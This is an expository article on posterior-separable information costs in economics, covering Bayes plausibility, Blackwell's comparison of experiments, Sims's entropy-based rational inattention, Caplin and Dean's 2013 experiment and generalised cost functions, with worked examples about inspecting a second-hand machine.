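# Posterior-Separable Information Costs and Cost Ceilings on Information Acquisition

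## Experiments, beliefs and Sims's limit on information (to 2012)

In economics and decision theory, an information cost is a rule that assigns a number to every way of learning something before acting, representing the time, money or mental effort the learner gives up. Posterior-separable costs are a family of such rules. They assign a number to each belief the learner may end up with, and the cost of learning is the average of those numbers. The economists Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and John Leahy developed the theory of this family from 2013 on, generalising an older rule based on entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon devised for communications engineering in 1948 and Christopher Sims brought into economics fifty years later. Sims assumed that people have a fixed capacity for taking in information, and other economists then replaced this limit with a cost. Both versions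 use the same few ideas about experiments and beliefs, many of which come from the statistics of the early 1950s.

### Decision problems and experiments

A decision problem has a set of possible states, exactly one of which is true, a prior μ, a set of actions, and a payoff for every action in every state. The prior is the probability the decision-maker gives to each state before learning anything. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, write u(a, ω) for the payoff of action a in state ω and measure it in expected utility, so the decision-maker ranks uncertain prospects by their average payoff. Suppose a woman is thinking of buying a second-hand machine that is either sound or faulty. She considers the two states equally likely, so μ = 0.5, where μ is the probability that the machine is sound. She can buy or walk away. Her payoff is 1 if she buys a sound machine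 or walks away from a faulty one, and 0 otherwise.

Before choosing, she may inspect the machine. An inspection is an experiment in the statistical sense, a rule that fixes the probability of each signal in each state. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes an experiment as a table with a row for each state and a column for each signal, where the entries in each row sum to one. Suppose a sound machine passes the inspection with probability 0.4 and a faulty one with probability 0.1. The inspection is strict, and most machines fail it, including most sound ones.

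Bayes' rule turns the table into beliefs. After a pass, the buyer multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of a pass in that state, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for sound and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for faulty. The share of sound in the total is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. This is her posterior, the belief she holds after learning the result. After a fail, the products are 0.30 for sound and 0.45 for faulty, so her posterior is 0.4. The two totals, 0.25 and 0.75, are the probabilities of a pass and a fail. Before the inspection, she therefore faces a lottery over beliefs, with a 0.25 chance of ending at 0.8 and a 0.75 chance of ending at 0.4. This lottery is the posterior distribution, written Q.

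The average of the two posteriors, 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4, comes to 0.5, which is the prior. That holds for every experiment, and Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave the property the name of Bayes plausibility:

Σ Q(γ) γ = μ, the sum running over the posteriors γ.

If the buyer expected to come out of the inspection more confident on average than she went in, she ought to have been more confident already. Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved the converse, on which most of the later theory leans. Bayes plausibility is the only restriction there is. Any finite collection of posteriors that averages to the prior comes from some experiment, and a formula recovers it. In state ω, the signal that leads to the posterior γ must have probability

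π(γ | ω) = γ(ω) Q(γ) / μ(ω).

For the inspection, this gives a pass probability of 0.8 × 0.25/0.5 = 0.4 when the machine is sound and 0.2 × 0.25/0.5 = 0.1 when it is faulty, which matches the table. Choosing an experiment is therefore equivalent to choosing a Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors, and a theorist can define the cost on whichever is more convenient.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example shows how much freedom the restriction leaves. A judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and she wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A prosecutor, who wants a conviction regardless of guilt, designs the investigation and must report its result honestly. His best design always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. An incriminating result has probability 0.6 and raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 0.5,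 where she is willing to convict; the other result lowers it to 0. Her average belief is still 0.3, but she convicts 60 per cent of defendants, knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty.

### What a belief is worth

At any belief γ the decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The value of the belief is that highest payoff:

V(γ) = max over actions a of Σ γ(ω) u(a, ω).

For the buyer, V(γ) is the larger of γ and 1 − γ. Its graph is V-shaped, with a minimum of 0.5 at the belief where she is indifferent between her two actions. V is convex in every decision problem, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Börgers gives a short proof. Take two beliefs and a mixture of them, and let â be the best action at the mixture. The expected payoff of â at the mixture is the same mixture of its expected payoffs at the two beliefs.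 At each of those beliefs the decision-maker can choose â, so the value there is at least the expected payoff of â. The mixture of the two values is therefore at least the value at the mixture.

Since the posteriors average to the prior, the convexity of V gives Σ Q(γ)V(γ) ≥ V(μ). Free information never hurts a person who updates by Bayes' rule and acts on her own account, because she can ignore it. The difference between the two sides is the value of the experiment. With the strict inspection, the buyer buys after a pass and gets 0.8, and walks away after a fail and gets 0.6, for an average of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65. Without it she gets 0.5, so the inspection is worth 0.15.

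An experiment can also be worth nothing. A buyer who starts with a belief of 0.9 and runs a test that would move it to 0.95 or 0.6 will buy either way. The prosecutor's investigation does change the judge's decisions, but it is still worth nothing to her. If she acquits everyone, she is right 70 per cent of the time. After the investigation, she is always right in the 40 per cent of cases where she acquits and right half the time in the other 60 per cent, where she convicts, so she is still right 70 per cent of the time overall. The value of an experiment therefore depends on the decision as well as the experiment, whereas its cost, in the models that follow, depends only on the experiment and the prior.

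### Experiments that Blackwell's order cannot rank

Some experiments are better than others for every decision. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when this happens, following a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. In Blackwell (1951), *Comparison of Experiments*, experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, in every decision problem, a person can reach with A every pattern of expected losses that they can reach with B. Another ranking, which does not refer to decisions, places A above B if someone who has A's signals can produce B's by adding noise that does not depend on the state. In Börgers's tables, B is then A multiplied by a matrix that randomly relabels the signals.

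Suppose a careless clerk records half of the passes in the buyer's inspection as fails. A recorded pass still moves her belief to 0.8, but it now has probability 0.125, and a recorded fail moves her belief only to 0.457 instead of 0.4. She loses some information because of the errors, which cannot make her better off.

Blackwell proved in 1951 that adding noise can never make an experiment more informative, and that the two comparisons coincide when there are two states. Whether they coincide in general was then an open question. They do, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes. The 1951 paper also contains a third form of the comparison, which matters more for information costs than the other two. One experiment ranks above another exactly when the average of g(γ) over its posteriors γ is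 at least as large for every continuous convex function g. For each decision problem, the value V is one such function. Börgers shows that the posteriors of the higher-ranked experiment are those of the lower-ranked one, spread further apart without changing their average.

Blackwell showed that, with two states and two signals, one experiment ranks above another if and only if its lower posterior is at least as low and its higher posterior at least as high. Many pairs fail this test. The strict inspection has posteriors 0.4 and 0.8. An even-handed inspection, in which a sound machine passes with probability 0.676 and a faulty one fails with the same probability, has posteriors 0.324 and 0.676. Its fail is therefore stronger evidence of a fault, and its pass is weaker evidence of soundness. The buyer, who cares equally about both mistakes, prefers the even-handed inspection because she is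 right 67.6 per cent of the time instead of 65. A second buyer gains 1 from buying a sound machine, loses 3 from buying a faulty one, and gets 0 from not buying. He buys only if his belief that the machine is sound exceeds 0.75. The even-handed inspection never raises his belief that high, so it is worth nothing to him. The strict one raises it to 0.8 with probability 0.25, so it is worth 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

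Blackwell's own application was to sampling. Two characteristics have known frequencies in a population, and the question is whether they are independent or overlap to some other known degree. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of people have a disease and 40 per cent carry a gene variant, and that either 8 per cent have both, as independence implies, or 12 per cent do. The investigator thinks the two equally likely. She may draw a person from the sick, the healthy, the carriers or the non-carriers, and check for the other characteristic. Drawing from the sick moves her belief in a link from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6, while drawing from the healthy moves it only to 0.467 or 0.52. Blackwell showed that, in general, the rarest group is the best one to sample, which here is the sick. Drawing from the carriers gives 0.467 or 0.6 and drawing from the non-carriers gives 0.4 or 0.52, and neither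 of these ranks above the other.

So the Blackwell order is partial and cannot serve as a cost. It also falls short as a theory of what people learn. The experiment that fully reveals the state is at the top of the order, and a decision-maker free to run any experiment has no reason to choose another. If people in fact learn less than everything, something must hold them back, and the theory has to assign it a number for every experiment, including those the order does not rank.

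### Entropy and mutual information

The number that Sims chose was Shannon's. The entropy of a belief γ is

H(γ) = −Σ γ(ω) ln γ(ω),

where a state of probability zero adds nothing. It is zero at certainty and largest when all states are equally likely; with M equally likely states it equals ln M. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Engineers use logarithms to base two and count in bits, and one nat is 1.44 bits, so that the answer to a fair yes-or-no question carries one bit, or 0.693 nats.

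The information in an experiment is the amount by which entropy falls on average:

I = H(μ) − Σ Q(γ) H(γ).

This is the mutual information between the state and the signal. Caplin and colleagues use the strict inspection's numbers as their running example. The entropy is 0.693 nats at the prior of 0.5, 0.500 at the posterior of 0.8 and 0.673 at the posterior of 0.4. The average over posteriors is 0.25 × 0.500 + 0.75 × 0.673 = 0.630. The mutual information is therefore 0.693 − 0.630 = 0.063 nats, or about an eleventh of a bit. Learning the state for certain would take 0.693 nats, roughly eleven times as much.

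A single signal can raise entropy. The prosecutor's incriminating result moves the judge's belief from 0.3, where entropy is 0.611, to 0.5, where it is 0.693. Average entropy still falls, by 0.195 nats, because entropy is a concave function of the belief, so its average over a spread of beliefs is lower than its value at their mean. Since minus entropy is convex, Blackwell's test implies that an experiment ranked higher in his order has at least as much mutual information. Mutual information also compares pairs that his order leaves unranked. The even-handed inspection, with posteriors 0.324 and 0.676, has 0.063 nats of mutual information, the same as the strict one to three decimals (the figures were chosen to match), even though different buyers rank the two inspections in opposite ways.

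One argument for using this function rather than another is based on the cost of asking questions. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, consider a person who learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost each. By Shannon's coding theorem, the cost is then proportional to the expected fall in entropy. Another argument is axiomatic. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, identify the axiom that distinguishes entropy from the alternatives. It requires that it make no difference whether a person learns the state all at once or learns first which group of states it belongs to and then which member of the group it is. For example, if two buses may each be fast or slow, with all four combinations equally likely, learning everything at once takes ln 4 = 1.386 nats, which is the same as learning about the red bus and then the blue one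 at 0.693 nats each.

Matějka and McKay use their bus example to show how little the measure restricts what a person learns. With one bit, a person can learn whether the red bus is fast and nothing about the blue one, or get a noisy signal about all four combinations of their speeds. In the model, the person chooses between these signals according to the payoffs. This freedom is realistic for someone who can search a database or question an expert, but much less so for someone who has to go and look. Sims drew a similar distinction, discussed below.

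### Sims's fixed capacity

Sims, a macroeconomist, wanted to explain why prices, spending and other economic variables respond slowly to news. Economists had modelled the slowness with costs of changing prices, adjustment costs and delays in information. In Sims (2006), *Rational Inattention*, he objected that these devices fit the data only with elaborate schemes that are hard to connect to observation. In the data, variables respond slowly and smoothly to one another but also make jagged movements of their own. Limited attention would produce both patterns, because people would react weakly to news and their reactions would contain noise. He added that most people come across far more relevant information every day than they act on.

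Sims borrowed the formal limit from engineering. In Shannon's theory, a channel is a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs and the probability of each output given each input. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that it allows. Shannon had shown that, with suitable coding, anyone can send messages of any kind, in any medium, at a rate as close to capacity as they like. Sims treated a person as a channel, with the state of the economy as input and her actions as output. He proposed this in a 1998 paper, whose appendix argued for capacity as a model of inattention. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims 2003) showed that the constraint can act much like an adjustment cost in standard control problems, and explicitly solved simple economic models with quadratic losses.

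Maćkowiak and colleagues analyse a manager who sets a price. Her ideal price moves with market conditions, her losses grow with the square of the pricing error, and her uncertainty about the market is normal with variance σ². The best signal is then the true value plus normal noise, and its mutual information is ½ ln(σ²/s²), where s² is the variance that remains after the signal. Under a capacity of k nats, the remaining variance is at least σ²e^(−2k). On average the manager then moves her price by a fraction 1 − e^(−2k) of the move she would make with full knowledge, so her sluggishness depends only on k. With a capacity of half a bit (0.35 nats), the fraction is one half.

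In the 2006 paper Sims dropped the quadratic losses. A person with uncertain wealth w chooses how much to consume now, c, and saves the rest for later, with payoff log c + log(w − c). Under certainty she would consume half. Sims lets her choose the joint distribution of consumption and wealth, provided that the distribution of wealth does not change and the mutual information between c and w does not exceed the capacity. This choice combines an experiment with a plan of action, since the distribution of c given w determines how closely her spending tracks her wealth. In the solution, wealth given consumption is spread around 2c, more tightly the larger the capacity. Average wealth is higher than twice consumption, and Sims interprets the excess as precautionary saving caused by the limit on information. With linear utility and a discounted future the effect is reversed, because only uncertainty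 about wealth then keeps her from consuming everything at once, and a larger capacity means less saving.

Shannon's theorems concern the average rate of transmission over time and do not cap the content of any one signal over a short interval, as Woodford (2008) points out in *Inattention as a Source of Randomized Discrete Adjustment*. They suggest a ceiling on the information behind a single decision but do not imply one, so imposing it is a modelling choice. Sims himself meant the ceiling for information that is freely available but goes unused because a mind can process only so much. The head of a drug company might commission a clinical trial, commission a focus group to compare two packages, or step outside to see whether it is raining. If the odds are even in advance, each yields exactly one bit, but their costs have nothing to do with the entropy they remove, so measuring them in bits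 does not help in choosing among them.

### From a ceiling to a price

When Sims solved the saving problem with a limit on information, the constraint introduced a Lagrange multiplier, which he called the shadow price of capacity. It measures the extra payoff from one more unit of capacity. Sims observed that, for the same capacity, the shadow price is higher when the prior is more uncertain, so it is not fixed for a given person.

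Woodford started from a price of information. In his model, a firm must decide whether to review the price it charges, and reviewing has a fixed cost. Before deciding, the firm can buy any signal about market conditions at a price per nat. He proved that the firm should buy a signal with only two values, "review" and "don't review", because with a finer signal it would pay for information that never changes its decision. He also showed that the best such signal is random, so the probability of a review varies smoothly with the size of the pricing error. A companion paper, *Information-Constrained State-Dependent Pricing* (2008), studies a family of models that differ in the price of information. When information is free, the firm reviews exactly when it should. As the price of information grows without bound, the model approaches Guillermo Calvo's, a standard model in monetary economics in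 which the chance of a review is the same whatever the market conditions.

Early work on rational inattention mostly concerned actions on a continuous scale, such as a price or a level of spending. Engh (2026) credits the main results for a finite list of actions to Matějka and McKay, followed by Caplin, Dean and Leahy. In Matějka and McKay's draft of February 2011, the agent already maximises the expected value of the chosen option less an information cost; the finished article appeared in 2015. They found that the probability of each choice follows a version of the logit formula used in the statistics of consumer demand. They too showed that an optimal decision-maker never reaches two different posteriors that lead to the same action. The mutual information between state and signal, which determines the experiment's cost, therefore equals the mutual information between state and action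 in Sims's constraint.

With the notation in place, both problems take a line each. In both the decision-maker chooses a Bayes-plausible posterior distribution Q. In the price problem, with κ as the price of information, she chooses it to

maximise Σ Q(γ) V(γ) − κ [H(μ) − Σ Q(γ) H(γ)].

In the ceiling problem, with k as the cost ceiling, she chooses it to

maximise Σ Q(γ) V(γ) subject to H(μ) − Σ Q(γ) H(γ) ≤ k.

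The term in H can be replaced with another measure of cost without changing the form of either problem, as Caplin and his coauthors later did.

If the buyer of the machine faces a ceiling of 0.063 nats, the strict inspection just fits under it and earns her 0.65. The even-handed inspection also fits and earns 0.676, the most any experiment within the ceiling can earn. If the ceiling is replaced by a charge of 1.36 units of payoff per nat, she again chooses the even-handed inspection. She pays 0.086 for it and keeps 0.590, which is more than the 0.5 she would get by guessing. The price of 1.36 is the shadow price of the ceiling. Woodford noted that, for his firm, varying the ceiling produces the same policies as varying the price, with a higher price matching a lower ceiling.

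The correspondence holds for one decision problem at a time. Matějka and McKay describe Sims's capacity as a cost that jumps from zero to infinity at a certain amount of information. For a single problem, they say, one need only replace the price by the shadow price, but the two formulations are no longer equivalent when the problem changes. When more is at stake, a decision-maker who faces a price can acquire more information, but one whose ceiling already binds cannot.

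Woodford preferred a constant unit cost of information to a ceiling because any one task takes up a small part of a person's attention. She could give the task more if it mattered enough, so the cost of attending to it is the value of that attention elsewhere. Sims would probably have agreed, since he too thought of capacity as one stock that a person divides among many uses. But on this account the unit cost results from the ceiling on total capacity. It stays constant only while the task is small and the rest of her affairs do not change. For a person facing a single demanding decision, the argument favours the ceiling.

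## Caplin and coauthors define a cost on posterior beliefs (2013–2022)

Experiments can test whether people behave as if information has a constant cost per nat. The experimenter sets a simple task, raises the reward for a correct answer, and measures how much accuracy improves. If a fixed ceiling on information binds, accuracy should not improve. If the cost per nat is constant, accuracy should improve at a rate the theory specifies in advance. Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, ran this test and found a smaller improvement than a constant cost implies. In response, they replaced entropy with a general convex function, which introduced posterior-separable costs.

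### The 2013 experiment

Subjects looked at a screen showing 100 balls, some red and the rest blue. In the easy treatment, with 41 subjects, either 47 or 53 of the balls were red. In the hard treatment, with 46 subjects, either 49 or 51 were red. Subjects knew the two numbers were equally likely. They chose between two actions, one paying a prize if red was in the minority and the other paying the same prize if red was in the majority. The prize was $2, $10, $20 or $30. Each subject faced each prize 50 times, and at the end the experimenters paid out on one randomly chosen round of the 200. Fifty repetitions are enough to estimate how often a person takes each action in each state.

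With two equally likely states and symmetric payoffs, the Shannon cost gives a one-line prediction. If the price of information is κ and the prize is x, the probability of a correct choice is

1 / (1 + e^(−x/κ)).

The logarithm of the odds of being right is then x/κ, which is proportional to the prize, so accuracy at one prize determines accuracy at every other. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time for $2 should be right 88 per cent of the time for $10 and 98 per cent for $20. Dividing each of the four prizes by the log odds observed at that prize gives four estimates of κ, which should agree.

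Accuracy rose with the prize in both treatments, which could not happen under a binding ceiling, but the estimate of κ rose too. In the easy treatment, the estimate differed significantly between every pair of prize levels, and in the hard one, between every pair except $20 and $30. Subjects' attention increased with the prize, but by less than the Shannon cost implies.

Risk aversion could produce the same pattern. If $30 is worth less than fifteen times $2 to a subject, an analyst who measures rewards in dollars will overstate the reward at $30 and so overstate κ. Caplin and Dean therefore asked subjects to choose between safer and riskier lotteries and estimated a utility function for each of them. They restricted the comparison to the 50 subjects who chose consistently among the lotteries, never ignored the balls altogether and never acted against their own posteriors. With utility linear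 in money, 17 of the 50 (34 per cent) had a significantly higher κ at $30 than at $2. With the estimated utilities, 13 (26 per cent) had a significantly higher κ and two had a significantly lower one. At the 10 per cent level used in the test, chance alone would produce a few significant differences in each direction, which would account for the two subjects but hardly for the 13. Risk aversion therefore explains some of the shortfall but not most of it. Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, later reached the same conclusion about the Shannon cost with new experiments.

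### The definition

Caplin and Dean kept the form of the Shannon cost and changed the function inside it. Minus entropy is a strictly convex function of the belief, and they allowed any strictly convex function T (they wrote it G) in its place:

K(μ, Q) = Σ Q(γ) T(γ) − T(μ).

Setting T = −κH gives the Shannon cost. T now includes the unit cost of information, κ, so K is in the same units as payoffs.

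Because T is strictly convex and the posteriors average to the prior, the average of T over the posteriors exceeds T at the prior whenever there is more than one posterior. Every informative experiment therefore has a positive cost. An experiment that moves a belief only slightly away from γ costs about half the second derivative of T at γ times the average squared movement, so a small gain in certainty costs more where T curves more sharply.

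Subtracting T(μ) makes the cost of learning nothing zero, because a person who learns nothing stays at the prior with certainty and the sum reduces to T(μ).

Many different functions T give the same cost. For the buyer of the second-hand machine, whose belief γ is the probability that the machine is sound, replacing T(γ) with T(γ) + a + bγ adds a + b Σ Q(γ)γ to the average and a + bμ to the part subtracted. These are equal by Bayes plausibility, so they cancel. The same argument works with more states, using one coefficient for each state. T(γ) by itself is therefore not the cost of holding belief γ, since adding a constant or a linear term can change it to any number while the total cost stays the same.

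A theorist can use this freedom to choose the version of T that is zero and flat at the prior. Each T(γ) is then the nonnegative cost of moving from the prior to γ. Zhong (2018) writes the general class this way in *The Indirect Cost of Information*, as an expected divergence of the posterior from the prior. For the strict inspection, with the Shannon cost and κ = 1, the cost is 0.193 for moving from 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.020 for moving from 0.5 to 0.4. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.25 and 0.75, these sum to the familiar 0.063.

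### Entropies other than Shannon's

To fit their data, Caplin and Dean used a family of functions T with one extra parameter, ρ. Apart from constants, which do not matter, it is

T(γ) = κ [Σ γ(ω)^(2−ρ) − 1] / [(ρ − 1)(ρ − 2)],

with the Shannon function κ Σ γ(ω) ln γ(ω) as the limit at ρ = 1 and −κ Σ ln γ(ω) as the limit at ρ = 2. With two states, the second derivative is κ[γ^(−ρ) + (1 − γ)^(−ρ)], which shows what ρ does. The larger it is, the faster the local price climbs as the belief approaches certainty. Below ρ = 1 the marginal cost stays finite all the way, so a person with enough at stake will pay to learn the truth for sure. From ρ = 1 upwards nobody ever does.

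Two older measures of uncertainty, Tsallis entropy and variance, belong to the family. The physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed the generalised entropy (1 − Σ γ(ω)^q)/(q − 1) in 1988, and Caplin and colleagues name it as an example of the class. Setting q = 2 − ρ and multiplying by −κ/q gives the function above. At ρ = 0 with two states, T(γ) is −κγ(1 − γ), which is −κ times the variance of a variable that is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The cost is then κ times the expected fall in that variance.

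The costs of the buyer's two inspections and of learning the truth depend heavily on ρ. The price κ is 1 in every row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Cost | ρ | Strict inspection (posteriors 0.4 and 0.8) | Even-handed inspection (0.324 and 0.676) | Learning the state for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual variance | 0 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.25 |
| Shannon | 1 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.693 |
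| Minus the sum of logs | 2 | 0.142 | 0.132 | infinite |
| Caplin and Dean's best fit | 7.01 | 27.0 | 7.5 | infinite |

With the fitted ρ, the strict inspection costs 3.6 times as much as the even-handed one because it sometimes moves the buyer's belief as far as 0.8.

The best-fitting Shannon cost has a κ of 8.7 in the easy treatment and 22.2 in the hard one, in dollars of prize per nat. The experimenters paid for one round in 200, so these are about 4 and 11 cents per nat in expectation. The mean squared difference between predicted and observed posteriors is 0.020. When Caplin and Dean let ρ vary, but held it equal across the treatments, they estimated it at 7.01 and the error fell to 0.002. An additional parameter can only improve the fit, so they also compared the models by the Akaike information criterion, which penalises parameters. The score fell from 10,028 to 9,521, and a lower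 score is better.

The general cost fits better because it makes accuracy rise less with the prize. In the easy treatment, the fitted Shannon cost implies accuracies of 56, 76, 91 and 97 per cent for the four prizes, while the fitted general cost implies roughly 76, 82, 84 and 85 per cent. In the Shannon model the local cost of information is 1.6 times as high at a belief of 0.8 as at 0.5, and at ρ = 7.01 it is about 300 times as high. A person with the fitted general cost therefore acquires a fair amount of information for $2 and very little more for $30. However, Caplin and Dean estimated ρ from the same data that had led them to look for a new cost, so the fit shows that the family is flexible enough, but not that 7 is the right value for any other task.

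When the state is a number, such as a price or a temperature, residual variance has another version, in which the cost is the expected fall in the variance of the state itself. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, computes this quantity for a normally distributed state, as the value of a signal to someone whose loss is her squared error. Learning such a state exactly has infinite Shannon cost, whereas the variance can fall by no more than its initial value. With more than two states, this version falls outside the 2013 definition, because minus the variance is a convex function of beliefs but not a strictly convex one. Suppose the state is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an experiment reveals only whether it is 0. The variance is 2/3 beforehand. Afterwards it is 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, so it is still 2/3 on average, and the experiment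 has zero cost even though it is informative. The ρ = 0 member of Caplin and Dean's family avoids this problem by adding up a variance for each state, and it gives the same experiment a cost of 1/6.

### Better experiments cost more

Every cost in the class respects Blackwell's order. If experiment B is experiment A with added noise, each posterior of B is an average of posteriors of A, because the noise mixes A's signals. Since T is strictly convex, its value at an average of posteriors is at most the average of its values at those posteriors. Averaging over B's posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, shows that B's cost is at most A's, and strictly lower if the noise destroys any information.

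For example, when the careless clerk records half of the passes as fails, the buyer's belief after a recorded fail is 0.457, a mixture of 0.8 with weight 1/7 and 0.4 with weight 6/7. The Shannon cost of the inspection drops from 0.063 to 0.027.

Repeating an experiment works in the opposite direction. Liang considers a signal that is correct with probability 3/4 in either of two equally likely states. Observing it once leads to a belief of 0.75 or 0.25. Observing it twice, with independent errors, leads to 0.9 or 0.1 with probability 5/16 each, and back to 0.5 with probability 3/8, when the two signals disagree. Every cost in the class is higher for two observations than for one, but members of the class differ on whether the second observation adds more or less than the first. The Shannon cost is 0.131 for one observation and 0.230 for two, so the second adds less. At ρ = 2 the costs are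 0.288 and 0.639, so the second adds more.

### Linearity in mixtures

Suppose the buyer tosses a coin, runs the strict inspection if it lands heads and does nothing if it lands tails. Her posterior distribution is an even mixture of the inspection's and the one that stays at the prior. More generally, let Q and R be two posterior distributions with the same prior. The cost is a sum weighted by the probabilities of the posteriors, so

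K(μ, αQ + (1 − α)R) = αK(μ, Q) + (1 − α)K(μ, R).

A half chance of an inspection costs half as much as the inspection, here 0.032 instead of 0.063.

At a given prior, linearity in mixtures is nearly all that distinguishes posterior-separable costs. Any cost that is linear in mixtures has the form Σ Q(γ)t(γ) for some function t. If learning nothing is free, t is zero at the prior. If better experiments cost strictly more, t must be strictly convex, since splitting one posterior into two gives a better experiment. Few people would dispute these two conditions, so linearity is the substantive assumption. Denti (2022), in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, calls posterior separability nearly universal in work on rational inattention, and finds experimental situations in which it is compelling and others in which it is not.

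Part of the assumption is hard to deny. A person who can toss a coin in private can always get the mixture for the average of the two costs, so the mixture cannot cost her more than that. It might cost her less, which linearity rules out. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 5*, gives the example of a cost equal to mutual information raised to a power σ. With σ = 2, the strict inspection costs 0.0040, and a half chance of it costs 0.0010, a quarter as much. Under this cost, each further nat of mutual information costs more than the last. Under a linear cost, learning more in one eventuality never raises the cost of learning in another.

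Linearity also means that the cost of a posterior does not depend on which other posteriors were possible. A posterior of 0.8 has the same cost, which is then weighted by its probability, whether a bad result would have led to 0.4 or 0.1. This suits costs that build up gradually, such as time spent looking at a screen, because people can stop when they are sure enough. It suits equipment less well, because a clinic that buys a scanner able to detect a rare disease pays the full price however rarely a scan leads to a confident diagnosis.

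Sims's limit on capacity, written as a cost that jumps from zero to infinity, also fails the condition. With a limit of 0.063 nats, learning the state for certain is impossible. But a 9 per cent chance of learning it for certain conveys 0.062 nats, so it has zero cost, whereas linearity would make its cost infinite. The quantity that Sims limits is still posterior-separable, so a cost ceiling is a limit on a posterior-separable cost.

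The 2013 experiment could not have tested linearity. It had a single prior and symmetric prizes, so a cost function mattered only through the cost it assigned to each level of accuracy. For any cost that rises with accuracy at an increasing rate, such as mutual information raised to a power above one, there is a symmetric T that assigns the same cost to each level. The data are evidence against Shannon's function, but they don't show whether to change the function, as Caplin and Dean did, or to give up linearity. Dean presents both options in his lecture. Later work has gone further in dropping linearity. In *Modeling information acquisition*, Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025) propose a large family of costs, Csiszár information, that shares only mutual information with the posterior-separable costs.

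### Costs that depend on the prior, and a change of names

In 2013 the term "posterior-separable" referred to costs with one function T for all priors. When John Leahy joined the project, the authors applied the term to a wider class. In the 2017 draft of *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, Caplin and colleagues call a cost posterior-separable if there is a strictly convex function T_μ for each prior μ, and the functions for different priors need not be related. They call the original class uniformly posterior-separable. The 2022 article uses the same two names, and Bloedel and colleagues credit it with the wider class. In work from before 2017, the term therefore probably has the narrower meaning.

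The wider class lets the cost of learning vary with the context, for example with the number of possible states. It also deals with an oddity of the narrower class, which Caplin and colleagues mention in a footnote to their 2019 draft. If T is the same for every prior, the cost of a given experiment changes with the prior. The even-handed inspection costs 0.063 nats to a buyer who starts at 0.5, but only 0.023 nats to a buyer who is already 90 per cent sure that the machine is sound, although the mechanic does the same work. This may be reasonable if the cost is the effort of changing one's mind, but not if it is the mechanic's fee, in which case T has to vary with the prior to cancel the effect.

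The drafts allow T to be infinite at beliefs that rule out a state, as it is for ρ = 2 and above. Caplin and colleagues require T to be the same across priors only at posteriors that are optimal in some decision problem. With the Shannon cost, no such posterior rules out a state that was possible under the prior, because the marginal cost becomes infinite as a state's probability approaches zero.

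The 2022 article added a third class, the invariant posterior-separable costs, which does not appear in the drafts of 2017 to 2019. Caplin and colleagues describe these as costs under which what people learn depends only on their uncertainty about payoffs. Suppose a faulty machine has either a bad motor or a bad gearbox, with equal probability, and the buyer loses the same amount in both cases. There are now three states, with prior probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The strict inspection cannot tell the two faults apart, so it leads to the beliefs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Its Shannon cost is still 0.063, because the entropy from not knowing which part is bad is the same on average before and after the inspection. At ρ = 0 the cost falls by a quarter, from 0.030 to 0.0225, only because the states are described in more detail.

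So residual variance, and Tsallis entropy in general, are uniformly posterior-separable without being invariant. The reverse case requires a T that depends on the prior. An example is

T_μ(γ) = Σ γ(ω)² / μ(ω) − 1,

the chi-squared distance that statisticians use to compare two distributions. It puts the cost of the strict inspection at 0.12, with two states or with three. The curvature of this T_μ depends on μ, however, so no single function can replace it at all priors. Both classes lie inside the posterior-separable one, and they overlap in a single family. Caplin, in *Attention and Information Theoretic Data Engineering*, writes that the Shannon cost alone is both. The article pairs each of the two classes with an axiom about observed choices, and the axioms together lead to the Shannon cost.

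Caplin and colleagues compare generalizing the Shannon cost to the uniform class with generalizing Cobb–Douglas utility to concave utility. A consumer with Cobb–Douglas utility spends a fixed share of income on each good whatever the prices, which economists find convenient but often false. Invariance is a similar restriction. A cost can be invariant without being posterior-separable. The α-mutual information, the subject of *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021), is invariant for every positive α but posterior-separable only when α = 1, the Shannon case.

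## Why the problem can be solved: net utilities and the concave envelope

Linearity in mixtures, the assumption that separates posterior-separable costs from most others, also makes the choice of experiment solvable. Even with two states and two actions, the buyer of the second-hand machine has infinitely many distributions of posteriors to choose from. With a posterior-separable cost, she can find the best one by drawing a curve for each action and resting a straight line on top of the curves. Caplin and Dean developed this method in 2013 for the Shannon cost and showed that it also works for any other strictly convex T.

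### Net utility

The buyer's expected payoff is Σ Q(γ)V(γ), and her cost is Σ Q(γ)T(γ) − T(μ). Both are averages over posteriors, so what she keeps is

Σ Q(γ) [V(γ) − T(γ)] + T(μ).

The last term is the same whatever she learns, and she can ignore it when she chooses. For each action a, Caplin and Dean define the net utility at a posterior as the expected payoff of the action there, minus T:

N_a(γ) = Σ γ(ω) u(a, ω) − T(γ).

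Since T(γ) is the same for every action, the action with the highest net utility at a posterior also has the highest expected payoff. Because the cost is linear in mixtures, she can calculate each net utility separately. Her problem is therefore to choose posteriors that average to the prior, and an action at each, to maximize average net utility.

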